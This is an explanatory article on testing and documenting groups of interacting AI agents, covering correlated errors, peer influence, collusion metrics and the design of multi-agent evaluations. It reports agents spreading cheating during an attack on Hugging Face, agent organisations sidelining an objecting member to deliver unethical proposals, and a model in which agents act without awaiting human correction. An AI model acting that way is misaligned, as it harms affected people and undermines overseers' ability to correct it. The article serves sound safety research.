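# Documenting and evaluating the behaviour of multiple interacting AI models

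## What is a group of interacting AI models, and how are models normally tested and documented?

A group of interacting AI models is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, through messages or through something they share, such as a file or a market. Companies already use such groups to write software and to pass customers' questions from one specialised agent to another. Developers still mostly test one model at a time. Studying a group means finding out what its members do together, recording it so that others can check it, and getting the results to the people who need them.

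A small market for second-hand goods shows all the parts of such a group. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees, gave each of them $100 to spend, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then posted adverts, made offers, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without human intervention. One seller's agent asked around $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, a buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In the one market whose deals the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

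The model behind those agents was Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model. A large language model is a program that its developer trains on huge amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. By itself, a model can only reply. An agent is a model running in software that lets it take actions, such as posting an advert or sending an offer, to pursue a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness. The harness prompts the model, carries out the actions the model selects, and feeds the outcome back to it for the next step.

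Each employee's agent ran as a separate instance, meaning one running copy of a model, with its own instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and another wanted an agent that opened with lowball offers. Both could run on the same model. The stored log of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions is its trace, and it is usually the only way to work out afterwards why a deal went the way it did. (Words like "haggle" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects. They carry no claim about what, if anything, an agent intends.)

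Anthropic held the market in four runs. A run is one complete execution of a test, from a fresh start to its end. In two runs, every agent used Opus. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The runs therefore differed in their mixture, meaning the models in a group and their proportions and roles.

Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, which had a median price of $12, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller. People did not seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. This was a pilot among self-selected colleagues, so the dollar figures may not carry over to other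 markets. A test of Haiku alone cannot produce this kind of figure, because the amount an agent loses by bargaining badly depends on the agent it bargains with.

Suppose a tester repeats the market with 68 agents unchanged and a different model behind the last one. The last agent, the one being evaluated, is the focal agent, and the other 68 are the background population. A solo baseline is the same task given to one agent alone, for comparison with the group. This works for a programming job, which one agent can attempt alone, but haggling needs at least two parties, so a tester has to find some other comparison.

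### How groups differ

The difference between deployments that matters most for control is who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. A single company can see and change less of the agents' activity in the second case than in the first, and less still in the third.

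"One owner or several" is ambiguous, though, because "owner" could mean the operator who runs an agent or the person or body it acts for, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call its principal in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Project Deal's office market had 69 principals, with opposed interests in every price, and one operator, the company that set up the market and all the agents. Conflicts of interest arise between principals, but the operator has the power to inspect traces or stop the agents, so it is worth asking about both.

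Groups also differ in whether their members are copies of one model or different models. Copies are convenient, but Reid and colleagues point out that when many instances come from one specification, a single flaw repeats across all of them, which has no real parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. The result is correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or an environment. Using different models spreads that risk to some extent, but the models may behave in ways that don't fit together.

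The channel between agents can be direct, such as messages, or indirect, such as shared files, prices or queues. Two agents that submit jobs to the same computing queue slow each other down without exchanging messages. The best-known indirect case did not involve advanced AI. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

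Indirect contact between agents is easy to overlook because nobody has to build it. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that they had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent hands sub-tasks to several worker agents in parallel. But assistants belonging to different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a company can have a group of interacting agents without having decided to create one.

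### Emergent behaviour

People often describe group behaviour as "emergent". Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a whole exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually, and they distinguish these from mere accumulation. This definition captures the intuition, but it leaves room for long arguments about what counts as a part exhibiting a behaviour. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that most claims of emergence are informal, so nobody can compare or properly dispute them.

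Their remedy is mathematical. A system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the parts taken together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. One of their tests picks a quantity V that describes the whole group and computes a score:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum over all agents of I(that agent's state now; V later)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive Ψ means that the group's present state predicts its future better than its members' separate contributions can explain. Riedl applied this measure to groups of ten agents that each proposed a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ψ was positive when V was the group's error.

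This is a stricter standard than most of the field uses, and it is hard to apply. The tester must choose V. The full decomposition becomes unworkable at six or more components, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the competing ways of calculating it rest on partly incompatible requirements. The score above is easier to compute and can serve as a first check, but it can be negative for a group that does have emergent properties if the members duplicate one another's information.

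For safety testing, emergent behaviour can be defined more plainly as group behaviour that tests of the individual members did not predict. To apply this definition, a tester writes down how they expect the group to behave based on the individual tests, runs the group, and compares the two. People who disagree about how wholes relate to their parts can still agree that the prediction failed.

"Did not predict" is deliberately weaker than the usual "cannot predict". Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, reserve their term "emergent systemic risk" for properties that *cannot* be observed in single-model evaluations, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes group dynamics that solo evaluations cannot predict. Those claims may well be true, but proving one would mean ruling out every possible solo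 test, while showing that solo tests did not predict a behaviour only requires checking the results of the tests that were run.

Under the plain definition, what counts as emergent depends on how good the solo tests were, so a careless tester will label too many behaviours emergent. This seems tolerable because the finding is still useful. It shows that someone should write a better solo test or, if no one can find one that catches the behaviour, that the group itself must be tested.

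### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then put both on the same simulated road. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment is small and the model is old, but the failure does not depend on the model being weak, because either rule works well if everybody follows it.

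Conflict is a failure to cooperate when goals differ but mutual gain is still possible. The report uses the term broadly, for any outcome that could be made better for someone without making anyone else worse off. In its hypothetical example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Each user gains a little, but if many assistants do this, restaurants look fully booked while tables sit empty.

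Collusion is cooperation where we want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Economists whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise found that margins over wholesale prices then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The evidence is indirect because the economists inferred collusion from the margins, and the algorithms were not language models. It does show that interactions between pricing programs can raise the prices drivers pay without any station owner having to arrange it.

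Several agents settling on a common course of action is a success when they are driving cars but a failure when they are setting fuel prices. A tester therefore has to say beforehand what the group is supposed to do, or nobody can score the results.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many earlier frameworks, lists multi-agent risks under the same three headings. Bisconti and colleagues combine this scheme with a second taxonomy, which covers flaws in the design of multi-agent systems. Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can contribute to the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (new goals or capabilities at the level of the group), and security weaknesses specific to multi-agent systems. The factors overlap, and the list is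 not presented as complete.

### Testing and documenting one model

Tests of a single model measure its capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do). Evaluation has mostly focused on capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A poor score may therefore reflect a lack of ability or only a failure to show it on that occasion.

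Propensities affect results even when systems are equally capable. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills suggest. Propensities also need to be scored differently from capabilities. The chance of success on a capability test rises with ability, whereas a propensity usually has to fall within a certain range. An investment agent, for example, can be too cautious or too reckless.

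*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, each on a scale from −3 to +3. Every question describes a situation and offers three actions: one that fits the stated objective, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. The battery is still at an early stage. A second model judged which range of the scale each of 8,374 questions targeted, without seeing the answer. Its judgment matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

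The battery's cooperativeness item shows a limit of testing models alone. Romero and colleagues note that cooperativeness needs two agents to interact, so they wrote questions that include a second agent, but only as a description in the text. The model reads about this partner and picks an option, and no partner replies, learns or retaliates. Such a test measures a stated choice about cooperation, which may not match what the same model does over fifty rounds with a real partner.

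Developers usually publish results like these in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A related format, the model card, dates from 2019, and Hammond and colleagues class it among the standard documentation tools for single systems. Even thorough cards for Opus and Haiku would not include the price of the bike, because that depends on how the two models interact. Hammond and colleagues also suggest documenting the connections between systems, for example with "ecosystem graphs" that map which products depend on which models and datasets.

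Suppose the office market had included models from two rival companies. Someone would have to test the group itself, with enough runs and enough different mixes of models to distinguish a pattern from chance. Someone would also have to record which models took part, their roles and instructions, and what happened, in enough detail for an outsider to check. The results would then have to reach people who did not run the test, starting with the other company and in some cases a regulator. Hammond and colleagues expected even the testing to be difficult. They said that developers may need to coordinate on it because their agents will interact in the real world, but that worries about commercial secrets could prevent this, and governments might have to help bring them together.

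## Why can tests of each model alone miss what a group does?

A test of one model shows how it responds to inputs that a tester chose. In a group, other agents write many of the inputs, and the harm or benefit often comes from how the agents interact. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group can lack a property that every member has.

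Tests of each model alone can miss what a group does partly because agents change each other's inputs. In the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to carry on, and cheating seems to have spread among them. Agents may also share blind spots, so adding more of them gives less protection than it appears to. And a task can be harmful as a whole even if each part is harmless, so a group of agents may complete a job that any one of them would have refused.

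### Shared blind spots

Suppose three agents review the same code, and each misses 10% of the faults when tested alone. A fault gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the faults get through, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. Each reviewer can still miss exactly 10% alone: the invisible 5%, plus one in nineteen of the rest. The share that all three miss is then

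0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%. Out of 10,000 faults, roughly 501 get through instead of 10, and the solo scores are the same in both cases.

Checking how often each pair of reviewers misses the same fault helps, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, individual scores and pairwise correlations together don't determine the rate at which all of them fail. Suppose each of the three reviewers misses 10% of faults, and each pair misses 5% in common. If every pair misses the same 5%, those faults get through. If each pair misses a different 5%, the third reviewer always catches those faults, and none get through.

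Chen also found that all 67 models in the sample, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail 2.3% of the problems. However, 17 is a small number, and a few wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

The closest real counterpart to the three reviewers is a panel of nine judges from seven model families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Taking the majority view of 100 people as correct, each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when independent errors would have led to fewer than one such pair.

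Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved by voting.

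Using models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, whoever made them. Strong models may therefore miss many of each other's errors when used to check one another.

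How a group combines its answers also affects its accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, so on about 14% of the questions at least one model was right but the vote was not.

These failures can occur without any interaction between the agents. Testing each model alone can reveal them if the tester gives every model the same items and records the result for each one. Summary scores don't show which failures the models share.

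### Agents that change each other's answers

A model may answer differently just because its prompt mentions a group, which makes interaction harder to study. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, therefore told every model that it was part of a group, even when it was alone. They asked six models, all now dated, to rate 90 moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about harming a few people for a greater good, and others were about giving strangers' welfare the same weight as one's own. Each model rated each statement 12 times alone. Then groups of six agents discussed each statement for four rounds in a shared chat, again 12 times. Some groups had six copies of one model, and others had one copy of each model. The researchers also ran a version with both the statements and the answer scale reversed.

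The agents that spoke first in a group answered much as the same models did alone, with no detectable difference in any of the 12 comparisons (six models, two wordings). Any later change therefore came from the discussion.

By the last round, groups of copies differed from the solo model in seven of the 12 comparisons, counting one borderline case. Most of the differences were small, with all but two below 0.1 on an effect-size scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). The largest, 0.32, came from Llama on the reversed statements, but it is based on only 2,729 of a possible 6,480 replies. Mixed groups moved further from the average of their members' solo answers, with an effect of 0.42 on the statements about harm, but they showed no detectable difference on the reversed versions of those statements.

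This is weaker evidence than the total of over 237,000 replies suggests. The significance tests count six agents in one conversation as separate observations, although by the last round they had usually converged on one answer. The prompt also invited agents to adopt a stronger argument when they saw one, and the researchers had chosen that prompt partly because it usually led to agreement. *MAEBE* does support the claim that discussion can move a group away from its members' solo answers, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the wording. The agents' stated reasons also varied widely. A judge model attributed 62.8% of Claude's relevant replies to peer pressure, and 0.2% of Gemini's.

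### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested agents on work tasks rather than on rating moral statements. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. For ten tasks, the organisation was a consultancy whose agents emailed each other, and for the other two it was a software team whose project manager assigned work to coders. Every task set a business goal against an ethical constraint. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had achieved through discriminatory lending.

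With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than the single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, a judge model scored ethics from 1 to 7 by how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The single agent scored 2.92 points higher. Excluding refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores and were more common when the agent worked alone, reduced the gap to 2.27. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also found the organisations' work less ethical, rating it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's.

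The traces suggest how this happened. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did their work without considering the ethics. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. If the objecting agent had been tested alone, it would have rightly passed, but the organisation would still have produced the harmful proposal.

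Shen and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out this conflict, so we can infer little about ordinary office work from the size of the gap. They claim only that there are realistic cases in which good behaviour by a single agent does not carry over to an organisation.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A group can also fail when no agent ignores a message. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept human correction. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. It counts as corrigible if it rates waiting at least as highly as each of the other two options.

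In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite unsure of both figures (a standard deviation of 1). If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, and the result is the weighted average of the two. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. The table shows what each agent expects to gain, with the first agent's figure first.

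| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the second agent is off, the first does best by waiting (0.49, against 0.48 for acting). The same is true of the second agent when the first is off, so both pass when tested alone. But if the second agent acts, the first does better by acting too (−0.10, against −0.18 for waiting). If it waited, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The only stable outcome is that both act without asking, even though each would expect to gain more if both waited.

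The mathematics shows what the solo test leaves out. An agent in this model waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ is the gain it expects from acting, σ² is the variance of that estimate, and β is how erratically the human chooses (1 in this example). Alone, the first agent has an expected gain of 0.48 and a limit of 0.50, so it waits. Once the other agent acts, μ and σ² refer to the difference that the first campaign makes to the joint result. The expected gain is then 0.38, but the limit has dropped to 0.16.

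The example is close to the limit, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining payoffs. Their proof covers two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and never update their beliefs. It shows that agents that are corrigible alone may not be corrigible together, but not how often real agents would fail this way.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler case with two national cyber-defence agents. If both wait they get 6 each, and if both act they get 3 each. Both outcomes are stable. Which one occurs depends on what each agent expects of the other, so testing either agent with the other switched off cannot show which one will occur.

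### Could scripted messages replace group tests?

A sceptic might say that none of this calls for a group test. A language model receives other agents' messages as text, which a tester can write. On this view, a group run is just a long series of single-model steps, and a tester can reproduce any step by showing one model the right script.

This is true but incomplete, and scripted tests are useful. They are cheap to run, every model can face the same messages, and the tester can change one word to see its effect. They work well for checking whether an agent obeys a malicious request from a peer, or abandons a correct answer when five others disagree. Anderson accepts that a solo test might in theory elicit the same worrying behaviour, but says it cannot show how a larger group would evolve.

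A test with a fixed script leaves out feedback. Suppose one pricing program always charges 20% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 10% less than the first. Tested separately, the first program charges $60 when shown a price of $50, and the second charges $54 when shown $60. Neither response looks alarming. But when the two programs respond to each other, prices rise by 8% every round and double in about nine rounds. This kind of loop can raise the price of a textbook to $24 million.

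Anyone who knew both pricing rules could work this out on paper. Nobody has such a rule for a language model, and there are too many possible messages to find one by testing the model's response to each. Even in *MAEBE*, the other five agents could give an agent 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations of ratings in a single round, before counting their reasons. To script only the likely combinations for round four, a tester would have to know how the agents responded to each other in the first three rounds, and finding that out amounts to running the group.

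Shen and colleagues' experiment bears on this objection. They gave the single consultant a list of the organisation's roles and asked it to simulate its colleagues' deliberations before writing the proposal. The ethics gap still appeared. This was not quite a scripted test, because the model made up its colleagues' contributions instead of reading real messages. A better test would replay the messages from a recorded group run to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy behaved as the original had, the test would have reproduced the failure, but someone would have had to run the group first to get the messages. Scripted tests are therefore most useful after a group test, for finding the cause of a failure and checking a fix.

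### When solo tests do predict the group

Solo tests are sometimes enough, so not every question needs a group test. The clearest case is a set of agents that never see each other's output and share nothing that any of them can alter. A tester who has item-by-item results for such agents can count the faults that all of them missed. Agrawal and colleagues prove a similar result for corrigibility. If the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs, any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. This is because the other agents' actions add the same amount to the payoff of each of an agent's options, so they cannot change which option looks best.

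When language models do interact, how well solo tests predict the group's behaviour varies by task. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies, over six rounds of discussion. On dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, discussion raised the odds of a more accepting rating by about 80%. On dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly, so the solo answers were a reasonable guide to the group's.

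The ethics gap between models tested alone and in groups also varies by model. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for the two GPT models they tried, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. When they replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a software task about treating sepsis. In the other software task, recommending news articles, it stayed at 0.14. They could tell these cases apart only by running the organisations. A developer could reasonably rely on solo tests in a setting where group runs have already given matching results, but would have to check again after changing the model.

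## How is a test of several interacting models designed and scored?

To test a group of models, researchers set up the agents and their environment, let them interact, and score what happens. The score means little without a baseline, such as the same agents run separately. Agents in the same run influence each other, so a run with a thousand agents may provide little more evidence than a run with ten.

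### Setting up the group

A tester begins by deciding what to judge: one agent, the whole group, or the rules they act under. In Anthropic's office market, judging one agent would mean asking how much one buyer's agent, the focal agent, pays. Judging the group would mean asking whether the goods reach the people who value them most. To judge the rules, the tester would keep them fixed and swap the agents, perhaps to see whether public offers still lead to fair prices when a tenth of the sellers' agents lie. A single run can look good by one of these standards and bad by another. (Choosing which models to combine is a separate problem, since the possible mixtures quickly outnumber the runs anyone can afford.)

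The wording of the agents' goals can greatly change the outcome. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world look for food, message their neighbours and leave written notes for others. With minimal guidance, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When the prompt encouraged creativity, each agent wrote nearly twice as many notes, but the agents neglected food and the populations died out after 108 steps. A tester who tried only the second prompt might have concluded that the model can't keep a population alive.

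The tester also decides what each agent knows, and a difference in knowledge is easy to mistake for a difference in behaviour. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) split eight copies of a model into two sets of four, which separately discussed how to divide a public budget. Afterwards, agents predicted the choices of their own set with an average error of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the other set. Each agent had talked with its own set and had seen nothing from the other, so this gap does not establish group loyalty or mutual understanding. Zheng and colleagues accept that a fair comparison would give each agent equal information about both sets.

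Test designers also need to change channels and shared resources one at a time, or nobody can tell which change mattered. *TerraLingua* includes a version with plentiful food, where populations lasted only 419 steps. But that version also let agents see their last 20 steps instead of only the current one. A better comparison is with the version that had the same longer memory but scarce food, where populations lasted 755 steps. The apparent effect of plentiful food is much smaller in this comparison, and with five runs per version it may be partly chance.

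Runs also have to be long enough for differences between conditions to develop. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with different personas discuss a contested political question for ten rounds, and measured how widely their opinions were spread. Among agents kept apart, the spread shrank a lot by the second round and then barely changed. In groups where every agent read all the others, it kept falling. On the reported averages, a test that stopped after two rounds would have found a gap between the two conditions only about a fifth as large as after ten.

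### Testing the software as well as the models

Two groups with the same models and instructions can behave differently if their harnesses differ. Developers often build a harness from a framework, a ready-made kit for connecting models to tools and to each other. Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *MASEval* that testers should evaluate the whole system, including the harness. They ran three models of similar price and speed in three frameworks, on six kinds of task.

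The gap between the best and worst model averaged 14.2 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst framework averaged 12.4. On one set of travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in one framework and 59.5 in another. The averages probably overstate both effects, because the best and worst of three noisy scores will differ even if the true scores are equal. But since the noise inflates both figures, it is little reason to think the choice of framework is unimportant.

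Emde and colleagues saw one failure only when GPT-5-mini ran in a framework called smolagents. The framework required a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by asking the user one question after another. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the same call up to 23 times. Testing GPT-5-mini in another framework would have missed this, so a company that wants to know how its product will behave has to test it in the framework it will actually use.

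### Three controls

The first control is a solo baseline, such as the single consultant in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The main difficulty is that a group of ten agents may make ten times as many calls to the model as one agent, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work. A fairer baseline gives the single agent the same total number of calls, for example by letting it draft and revise its answer several times.

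Another control keeps the members and their instructions but removes communication. Fadel and colleagues paired every group run with a run in which the same 25 agents saw only their own earlier text. Both runs used the same first round, so they started from the same spread of opinion. The measure is then

loss due to interaction = final variance of the separated agents − final variance of the group

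where variance is the spread of the agents' positions on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The loss was positive in 98 of 108 comparisons. The control matters here because the separated agents had already lost 44% of their variance on average. In the groups where everyone read everyone else, the average loss was 86%, and without the control all of it would have looked like the effect of discussion.

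Removing communication from a test can accidentally remove other things too, such as the writing agents do when they talk. Zheng and colleagues gave their agents a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the budget discussion, and added up the changes across five traits. In one scenario, agents that did nothing in between changed by 0.76 points, while agents that talked for 30 rounds changed by 1.68, which looks like a large effect of conversation. But other agents that spent the same number of model calls writing privately changed by 1.45, so about three quarters of the apparent effect came from producing more text. The remaining 0.23 points could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and the results in the other scenario were similar. Zheng and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with agents that did nothing, but I would treat the private writers as the proper control for a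 claim about conversation.

Testers also have to say which channel they removed. In one version of *TerraLingua*, agents could write notes but not read them. They could still send messages and compete for the same food, so the comparison isolates the effect of the notes, not of communication in general. Cutting off messages between pricing agents tests whether they can keep prices high without communicating directly.

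Scripted peers, the third control, help isolate a cause. Suppose every seller's agent meets a buyer that offers $55, then $60, then $65, whatever the seller writes. Any difference in the final price must come from the seller's side. A less rigid option is a live peer that stays the same across tests. One benchmark that Emde and colleagues used sets the same attacking agent against every defender, so no defender gets an easier opponent. The conversations still differ because the attacker responds to what it reads.

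The controls are most informative together. If a failure disappears when the agents can't communicate, and scripted copies of the group's messages bring it back, the content of those messages is enough to cause it. If the copies don't bring it back, the cause may lie in how the agents respond to one another.

### What to measure

For many tasks, the simplest measures are the total payoff and the least individual payoff:

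total = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

least = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Here uᵢ is what agent i gains, in units that can be compared across agents. Suppose four agents share a computing queue. If each finishes 10 jobs, the total is 40 and the minimum is 10. If they finish 25, 15, 8 and 0, the total rises to 48 but the minimum falls to 0. A company that owns all four agents may prefer the second result, but four separate customers probably would not, especially the one whose agent finished no jobs.

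To study how a behaviour spreads, such as cheating on a task, a tester can measure the share of agents that adopt it after exposure:

adoption share = agents that start the behaviour after seeing it / agents that saw it and were not already doing it

If 40 such agents see a peer cheat and 18 of them then cheat, the share is 45%. This figure also needs a comparison group. If 10% of similar agents start cheating over the same period without seeing anyone do it, exposure accounts for at most 35 of the 45 percentage points. This assumes the two groups were alike to begin with, so the tester should choose at random which agents see the cheating.

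For markets, economists use a collusion index, which places the sellers' profit between two reference points:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means that the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a single monopolist. For example, suppose that two sellers have no costs, and each one sells 60 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If each sets the best price it can, given the other's, both charge $20 and earn $800. If they set prices jointly to earn as much as possible, both charge $30 and earn $900. Now suppose that two agents settle on $25. Each sells 35 units and earns $875, so the index is

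(875 − 800) / (900 − 800) = 0.75

The price is halfway between the two reference points, but the sellers have captured three quarters of the possible gain in profit. The index describes the outcome, not how the agents reached it. Agents that are bad at pricing could also end up at $25, so the tester still has to check whether they undercut a scripted rival when that would be profitable. Outside a simulation, the two reference profits are estimates.

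### Why 1,000 agents can count as 64

If one agent in a run has a bad idea, others may copy it. Their results then resemble each other more than results from separate runs would, and counting each agent as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. This was the weakness in *MAEBE*'s significance tests. The design effect shows by how much:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of agents per run and r is the correlation between agents in the same run. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information. It is the same calculation that Kohli used to turn nine judges into about two effective votes.

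For example, 20 runs of 50 agents with r = 0.3 have a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 agents give as much information as 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64, independent agents. The table shows the results for other arrangements, assuming r stays the same.

| Runs | Agents per run | Total agents | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
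| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 127 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

Making the groups ten times larger adds almost no information, while doubling the number of runs doubles it. Large groups may still be necessary, because some behaviour may appear only in them, but they don't reduce the need for repeated runs.

The value of r varies by test. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at between −0.08 and 0.13 for their groups of eight, which gives a design effect of up to 1.91. Estimates from only a few runs are unreliable. It is safer to reduce each run to one number and compare those numbers, as Zheng and colleagues also did for their main results.

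A few runs can establish only a little. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two sets of three. A two-sided permutation test, which counts these divisions, therefore can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, even if every result in one condition beats every result in the other. Four runs per condition lower the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03. Testing for rare failures takes far more runs. If 20 independent runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

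The number of runs varies widely between studies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated online forum, each with a different random seed. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), most conditions had one run because of limited computing power, and the confidence intervals came from resampling the agents within that run. Those intervals reflect variation between agents but not between runs. For conditions with several runs, the study resampled whole runs first and then the agents within each one, which accounts for both kinds of variation.

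Separate runs may also share starting conditions or benchmarks. Fadel and colleagues reused the same starting populations and networks across models and topics, and they acknowledge that their runs are therefore not fully independent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), many results came from the same six benchmarks, and accounting for this made some standard errors up to 2.9 times larger.

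### Scoring the traces

A failure may not show up in the payoffs, so someone usually has to read the traces as well. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures produced no error signal, and the system returned a plausible but useless answer.

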